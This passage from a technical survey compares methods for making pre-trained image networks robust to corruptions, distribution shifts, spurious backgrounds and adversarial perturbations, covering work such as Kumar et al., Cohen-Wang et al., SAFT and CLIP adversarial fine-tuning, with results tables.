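| Medium frequency (blur, snow) | 41.9% | 41.7% | 42.9% |
| High frequency (four kinds of noise) | 32.8% | 30.9% | 57.3% |
| Mixed (such as JPEG compression and pixelation) | 58.8% | 58.2% | 59.0% |
| All 19 | 46.8% | 46.6% | 52.9% |

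The frequency curriculum by itself helped with low-frequency corruptions but slightly lowered the overall average. About 85% of the full method's gain came from the four kinds of noise, including Gaussian noise, which also appeared in training. Accuracy on the other 15 corruptions rose by an average of only 1.1 points.

Even this gain disappeared with a bigger transformer trained on all of ImageNet. Its error on ImageNet-C was 56.7%, compared with 56.5% for ordinary DINOv2, and clean accuracy fell from 77.8% to 76.2%. The clear benefit was faster pre-training, which took 10.3 days instead of 16.6. Zhang and colleagues tested neither domain shift nor correlation shift.

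Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Ditch the Denoiser*, consider a different problem, in which all the available images are noisy. They first train a denoiser on these images. They then train DINOv2 on the denoised images before restarting training on the noisy ones, and the denoiser is not needed after pre-training. For severe noise, they also keep a frozen copy of the network from the first stage and train the new network to match its outputs on denoised images.

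On ImageNet with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation equals the full range of pixel values, this raised linear-probe accuracy by 4.8 points over ordinary DINOv2. Lu and colleagues also tested shot and speckle noise on a 100-class subset. In each case, the network was trained on the same kind of noise it was tested on. The gain is therefore useful when the noise is known in advance, as with a particular medical scanner, but it does not show robustness to unfamiliar corruption.

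### Giving the same object new backgrounds

If the shortcut is known, a generative model can remove it from the training pairs. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) cut the object out of each training image and use a diffusion model to paint four new backgrounds around it. Contrastive learning then matches two of these versions. A waterbird might appear by a lake in one version and in a forest in the other, so the background no longer identifies the pair.

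After this stage, they fine-tune the network with GroupDRO (Sagawa et al.), which gives more weight to groups with high loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy. DFR retrains only the last layer on group-balanced data, and DaC recombines parts of existing images.

| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| GroupDRO | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
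| DFR | 92.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% |
| DaC | 92.4% | 78.3% | 84.9% |
| Generated backgrounds, contrastive learning and GroupDRO | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

The lead over the best alternative is 0.1 points on both Waterbirds and NICO++, well within the variation between runs. On MetaShift it is 3.4 points, but each method's results vary by about two points. Contrastive learning appears to matter, because Waterbirds accuracy fell to 89.6% when Yadav and colleagues skipped it and used the generated images only for GroupDRO.

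This method is far from label-free pre-training. It starts from a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, uses class names to find the objects, and needs group labels for fine-tuning, whereas DFR and DaC use them only for validation.

All three test sets change the context around an object, as the generated images do. Yadav and colleagues did not test corruption or changes of style, and new photographic backgrounds do not train the network to recognise a bird in a sketch.

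## How much depends on the objective, and how much on data and fine-tuning?

Data and fine-tuning often matter more than the pre-training objective, although few experiments vary one of them while holding the others fixed. Pre-training can help a network handle images unlike any in its fine-tuning data, but it does little to correct a bias in those data, and full fine-tuning can undo part of the benefit. Adversarial fine-tuning can make a network resistant to attack even if its pre-training did not, but in two experiments from 2026 it lowered accuracy on shifted images that had not been attacked.

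### Unfamiliar images and biased data

In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) distinguish two reasons why a network fails under distribution shift. It may be unable to extrapolate, for example from daytime photographs to ones taken at night. They call this kind of shift out-of-support. Or the network may have learned a bias in its training data, such as that cats are usually indoors and dogs outdoors. A shift that only reverses those proportions is in-support, because the test data contain nothing new. Out-of-support and in-support shifts roughly match diversity and correlation shifts, respectively.

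Networks that are more accurate on ordinary images usually do better on shifted ones too. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a line to 78 networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, which predicts shifted accuracy from ImageNet accuracy. A pre-trained network's *effective robustness* is the amount by which its shifted accuracy exceeds that prediction. For example, if networks with 80% accuracy on ImageNet typically reach 30% on sketches, a pre-trained network that scores 80% on ImageNet and 40% on sketches has an effective robustness of 10 points.

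Some of the 55 pre-trained networks tested had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNet-V2, a newer test set that closely resembles the original, none had more than 1.8 points of effective robustness. The largest network had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion captioned images, so scale alone does not help with every shift.

Their theory uses logistic regression. Suppose all the fine-tuning inputs lie in a subspace $W$, as they do when some feature is always zero. Gradient descent from initial weights $w_{\text{init}}$ then converges to

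$$\hat w = w^*+\operatorname{proj}_{W^\perp}w_{\text{init}}.$$

The first term depends only on the fine-tuning data. The second is the part of the initial weights perpendicular to every fine-tuning input. Fine-tuning doesn't change this part, because each gradient is a weighted sum of those inputs and so has no component perpendicular to all of them.

Suppose a classifier uses three features: the animal's shape, the setting (indoors or outdoors), and how dark the photograph is. All the fine-tuning photographs are from daytime, so darkness is always 0. Fine-tuning determines the weights on shape and setting regardless of their initial values, but it doesn't change the weight on darkness. If pre-training set that weight to 0, the classifier ignores darkness at night. A random initial weight of 0.8 would push every night photograph towards the same class. Pre-training can therefore help at night,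 but it can't reduce reliance on the setting.

Deep networks need not follow this theorem exactly. It assumes that the loss has a minimum and that training reaches it, but a deep network can fit the same data in many ways, and training briefly or with a low learning rate keeps it near its starting point. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with low learning rates or for few epochs, it kept some robustness to a biased dataset, but its overall accuracy was lower. The theorem also does not cover linear probes, where pre-training determines which features the head can use, so it is compatible with the Waterbirds probes of Moayeri and colleagues, in which reliance on the background grew with the adversarial pre-training budget.

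### Testing the distinction on images

Cohen-Wang and colleagues first created shifts by editing ImageNet. In one in-support shift, half of the training images had a colour tint specific to their class, while the test images had random tints. In the other, common classes became rare and vice versa. The out-of-support shifts used tints or upside-down images that never appeared in training. CLIP and another pre-trained vision transformer had almost no effective robustness to the in-support shifts, but a good deal to the out-of-support shifts.

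Pre-training did help somewhat in one case, when 90% of the training images had their class's tint, possibly because a pre-trained network generalises better from the few images that break the pattern. Waterbirds, where 5% of the training images break the pattern, may be closer to this exception than to the general rule.

For natural shifts, the researchers trained a classifier to judge how much each test image resembled ImageNet. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, pre-training helped much more with the images that looked least like ImageNet, even after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. But only 162 of 50,889 sketches and 588 of 30,000 renditions counted as similar to ImageNet, so the estimates for those similar images come from small samples.

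Pre-training can also make extrapolation worse. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a network pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 that was highly sensitive to tennis balls, which are a class in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10. A network trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch was not highly sensitive to them.

### Sixty-four images without the bias

If pre-training handles unfamiliar images and the fine-tuning data determine the biases, a small, carefully chosen dataset might be enough for fine-tuning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to tell blond hair from other colours. In CelebA, 24% of women are blond but only 2% of men, so a network can use gender as a shortcut.

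Researchers took 32 photographs of women and used an image-editing model to make a copy of each with the opposite hair colour, giving 64 images. They kept only the changes inside the hair region, so that nothing else about the person could predict the label. They measured robustness as worst-group accuracy, with groups defined by gender and hair colour. CLIP fine-tuned on these images was accurate and much more robust than CLIP fine-tuned on all of CelebA, which was barely more robust than a network trained from scratch.

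Training from scratch on the edited images also reduced the bias, but needed many more images to reach similar accuracy. The pre-trained network generalized better from women to men, who were absent from the 64 images. Pre-training and unbiased data therefore helped in separate ways.

The baseline is plain fine-tuning on the full dataset, and methods designed to correct bias, such as GroupDRO or retraining the last layer on balanced groups (DFR), might narrow the gap. Someone also has to know which bias to remove, and a task with hundreds of classes would need far more than 64 images. Editing the images is not essential, since 64 unedited photographs of women, half of them blond, also worked, though less well.

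In another experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined pre-training with DFR to classify satellite images from later years and from under-represented regions. The two methods corrected mostly different mistakes, and using them together corrected most of both sets.

### How full fine-tuning distorts good features

Kumar and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning preserves a network's ability to extrapolate. They compared full fine-tuning, linear probing, and a two-step method that trains a linear probe first and then fine-tunes the whole network from there. They used networks pre-trained with CLIP or with contrastive learning on unlabelled images.

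| Test data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe | Probe, then full fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same distribution, average of 6 datasets | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| Shifted, average of 10 datasets | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 to STL | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| DomainNet, sketches to other styles | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Satellite images, North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |

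The linear probe beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted datasets. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, whose creators designed them to replicate the original data. Most of the average gap comes from DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. On DomainNet, full fine-tuning also did worse on new sketches (84.5% against 89.4%), so distribution shift does not explain all of that difference.

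Their explanation is that fine-tuning changes the features for the kind of data it sees and leaves the others behind. Suppose the correct output is $x_1+x_2$, and the network predicts

$$v\,(b_1x_1+b_2x_2),$$

where $v$ is the head. Pre-training has already found the right feature, with $b_1=b_2=1$, but $x_2$ is always 0 in the fine-tuning data. A linear probe keeps the feature, learns $v=1$ and is correct everywhere.

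Full fine-tuning from $v=0$ changes $v$ and $b_1$ together. With very small steps, $b_1^2-v^2$ stays at 1, and training ends when $vb_1=1$, at $v\approx0.79$ and $b_1\approx1.27$. Since $x_2$ never varied, $b_2$ is still 1. The network predicts 0.79 instead of 1 for the input $(0,1)$, although it fits the fine-tuning data perfectly. Stopping earlier would not help, because $v$ never gets above 0.79.

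The two-step method instead starts fine-tuning from the linear probe's head, because the loss in this example is then already zero and the features stay as they are. Kumar and colleagues proved that this works for a linear model with perfect pre-trained features, but the evidence for deep networks is experimental.

They also measured how far the features moved on a dataset of animal photographs. Full fine-tuning moved them by an average of 0.0188 for images from the training distribution and 0.0167 for shifted images. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but it is small. The two-step method moved the features by about 0.001 for both kinds of image, which more clearly supports the idea that a good initial head protects the features.

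The remedy depends on having good features to protect. With an older version of the contrastive method, full fine-tuning could beat the linear probe on shifted data. The remedy also does not correct bias, since Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that it did not make models more robust to the in-support shifts they tested.

### Comparing 40 pre-trained networks

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) adversarially fine-tunes 40 pre-trained networks on six small datasets with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, then tests them on clean images, three types of attack and 11 common corruptions. It fine-tunes each network in three ways: full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for five epochs, and a linear probe for 50 epochs.

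The benchmark adds up accuracy over six datasets and five test conditions, so dividing the total by 30 gives an average. The best network averaged 66% after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, while the best averages were about 41% after five epochs and about 43% with a linear probe. Larger networks also did better. The 66% came from a large network (80–90 million parameters), and after the same fine-tuning the best medium network (25–30 million) averaged 55% and the best small one (5–10 million) 53%.

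Adversarial pre-training was most useful when fine-tuning was limited. Adversarially pre-trained networks took the top three places both after five epochs of fine-tuning and with a linear probe. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best of them ranked ninth, and ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network pre-trained with standard supervised learning, ranked first. Salman and colleagues also found that adversarial pre-training produced much larger gains with linear probes than with full fine-tuning.

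The top-ranked network's lead may come partly from its data rather than its objective. It was pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, whereas all five adversarially pre-trained networks used the standard version with 1,000.

The top three medium-sized networks allow a cleaner comparison because they share an architecture (ConvNeXt-Tiny), ordinary training with labels, and the same fine-tuning loss. The network pre-trained on standard ImageNet averaged 52%, the one pre-trained on the larger dataset averaged 50%, and the one pre-trained on the larger dataset and then on standard ImageNet averaged 55%. More data did not help by itself, and all three scores are much closer to each other than to the best large network's score.

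The fine-tuning loss also affected the results. TRADES, which adds a penalty for changing predictions under attack to the ordinary loss on clean images, generally beat standard adversarial training, especially in large networks. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* also recommends using a different loss for fine-tuning than for adversarial pre-training, because the best adversarially pre-trained network was fine-tuned with a different loss on five of the six datasets. But all five of these networks had been pre-trained with standard adversarial training, so switching always meant using TRADES, which was generally the better loss anyway. The paper gives a p-value of 0.041, but if both losses were equally likely to win, TRADES would win on at least five of the six datasets about 11% of the time.

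Attacks make up three-fifths of the total score and corruptions one-fifth. The benchmark includes no domain shift or correlation shift, so a high rank is weak evidence that a model handles sketches or misleading backgrounds well.

### Does scale make the objective less important?

DINOv3, a family of self-supervised vision models from Meta, shows why data and objective are hard to separate at large scale. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a network with seven billion parameters for a million steps. The training data was a large, varied set of images selected automatically from unlabelled collections, plus a small amount of specialised data, including ImageNet. With the network frozen, DINOv3 performs about as well as CLIP-style models on whole-image tasks such as classification, and much better on tasks such as outlining objects.

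In networks with more than about 300 million parameters, the features of individual image patches got worse over long training runs, which reduced the benefit of making the network larger. To get the full benefit, Siméoni and colleagues had to change the training method in DINOv3, adding a phase called Gram anchoring that corrected the problem. DINOv3 also differs from DINOv2 in data, size and training schedule, so its overall lead does not show how much each difference contributed.

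### Adding resistance to attack after pre-training

If fine-tuning has so much influence, researchers could start from an ordinary pre-trained network and make only the fine-tuning adversarial. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) did this in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, using a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet. When they trained it adversarially on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, 5% of the weights accounted for 68% of the total gradient size.

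Their method, Sparse Adversarial Fine-Tuning (SAFT), uses this concentration.

1. Train adversarially for one epoch and add up the size of each weight's gradients.
2. Select the 5% of weights with the largest totals, searching only the transformer's main layers.
3. Continue adversarial training, updating only those weights.

The table compares it with LoRA, which freezes the network and trains small additional matrices. The CIFAR-10-C results are for the highest corruption severity. The time is for 40 epochs on one RTX 4090 graphics card.

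| Adversarial fine-tuning | Hours | Peak memory | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | – | 96.3% | 0.0% | 77.0% | – |
| All weights | 4.9 | 6.6 GiB | 85.0% | 41.2% | 69.6% | 72.8% |
| LoRA | 7.1 | 6.1 GiB | 79.5% | 38.6% | 65.5% | 66.5% |
| SAFT | 4.8 | 5.6 GiB | 82.6% | 41.6% | 68.3% | 70.0% |

SAFT matches full adversarial fine-tuning under attack and needs less memory, but it saves almost no time because it still computes every gradient. It is also less accurate on clean and corrupted images. Which weights are trained matters a great deal, as training a random 5% gave 11.9% accuracy under a PGD attack, compared with 44.4% for SAFT.

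All three kinds of adversarial fine-tuning lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 7 to 12 points, whereas Yi and colleagues found that it raised accuracy. The perturbation budget is one likely reason, since Yi and colleagues used 2/255 under the same norm, and Kireev and colleagues had found no benefit at 8/255. The starting network was also stronger here, with 77.0% accuracy on corrupted images before any adversarial training. The ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy hardly changed, from 0.80 before adversarial fine-tuning to 0.83 after SAFT.

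### Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP

CLIP allows a broader test because it can classify new datasets without further training. Earlier methods made it robust by fine-tuning it on attacked ImageNet images with class labels. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a million captioned web images and CLIP's original contrastive loss. Two penalties keep the features and predictions for attacked images close to those for clean images and to those of the original CLIP.

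They trained on a single A100 GPU with a perturbation budget of 1/255. Over 14 datasets, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from almost zero to 37.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 62.0% to 55.8%. The next table compares their method with PMG-AFT, which fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet. The last column uses a PGD attack.

| Test images | Original CLIP, clean | Tuned on ImageNet, clean | Tuned on web images, clean | Tuned on web images, attacked |
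|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNet | 59.8% | 61.7% | 52.4% | 31.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 65.1% | 59.9% | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 29.7% | 12.3% | 13.3% | 4.0% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 39.5% | 36.9% | 37.1% | 25.4% |
| ObjectNet | 33.3% | 21.5% | 22.4% | 10.7% |

Both methods lowered accuracy on clean images from every shifted dataset, most of all on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Part of the drop may come from fine-tuning itself. Kumar and colleagues fully fine-tuned a CLIP network on ImageNet without adversarial training. The network was about the same size but used smaller image patches, and it scored 27.8% on ImageNet-A, compared with 45.7% for a linear probe. But the drop was almost as large when adversarial training used varied web images and CLIP's own objective, which suggests that adversarial training also contributed.

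Xing and colleagues partly separated the effect of the data from that of the objective. They generated captions for ImageNet and used the contrastive loss to fine-tune CLIP on the captioned images. This improved robustness more than the earlier methods did, but less than using web images did. Both the objective and the data therefore helped, and adding more web images brought further gains.

Adversarial fine-tuning on this scale does not replace adversarial pre-training against stronger attacks. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the fine-tuned CLIP averaged 5.9% accuracy over the 14 datasets. ΔCLIP, a larger model trained adversarially with far more compute, reached 60.0% on ImageNet. The fine-tuning used a much smaller perturbation budget, so a fairer comparison would train both models at 4/255.

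### Using several encoders

Another way to limit the loss of clean accuracy is to keep a separate network for clean images. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, describe an earlier method that raised accuracy under attack from 35.6% to 62.3% but cut clean accuracy from 82.0% to 68.7%. Their own system, ZePAD, combines two adversarially fine-tuned self-supervised encoders with a third trained only on clean data from the task. It relies on whichever encoders are more confident about an image, since networks tend to be more confident about inputs that resemble their training data.

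With encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, ZePAD's average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.6%, compared with 93.3% for the undefended baseline. On house numbers (SVHN), accuracy rose from 66.4% to 94.6%. That gain probably comes from training an encoder on house numbers, not from the defence, since Utrera and colleagues reached 95.3% there by fine-tuning an ordinary network. ZePAD also has to train and run three encoders instead of one.

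It targets attacks in which someone uses a public encoder to create perturbations without knowing the final task. An attacker with access to the whole system could also try to manipulate the confidence scores. These scores may be unreliable under domain shift, because a sketch, for example, may resemble neither the clean nor the attacked photographs used in training.

### Recovering accuracy after adversarial training

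In *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) worked in the opposite direction. Their method, RiFT, starts with an adversarially trained network and fine-tunes one layer on clean images to regain some of the lost accuracy.

1. For each layer, find the change in weights that most increases the loss on attacked images, limiting the change to a tenth of the size of the layer's weights.
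2. Fine-tune the layer with the smallest increase on clean images, keeping the others frozen.
3. Average the old and new weights, choosing the mixture that improves clean accuracy most without reducing accuracy under attack.

Fine-tuning the layer provably adds no more to the adversarial loss than the increase found in step 1, as long as the weights stay within the same limit. Step 2 does not enforce that limit. The algorithm also attacks the images only once, without updating the attacks as the weights change, so it may underestimate the increase. The averaging in step 3 is therefore an important safeguard.

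On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, RiFT raised both clean and OOD accuracy by roughly 1.5 to 2 points without reducing resistance to attack. This gain is only a small part of the clean accuracy that a network usually loses in adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network, for example, lost eight points. But RiFT changes only one layer, so the fine-tuning takes little compute once the search in step 1 is complete.

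The OOD gain is compatible with the finding that fine-tuning distorts features, although Zhu and colleagues present the two as a contrast. Kumar and colleagues' theory predicts the most distortion when a new head starts from random or zero weights. RiFT instead fine-tunes on the dataset the network was already trained on, with a head that already suits its features.
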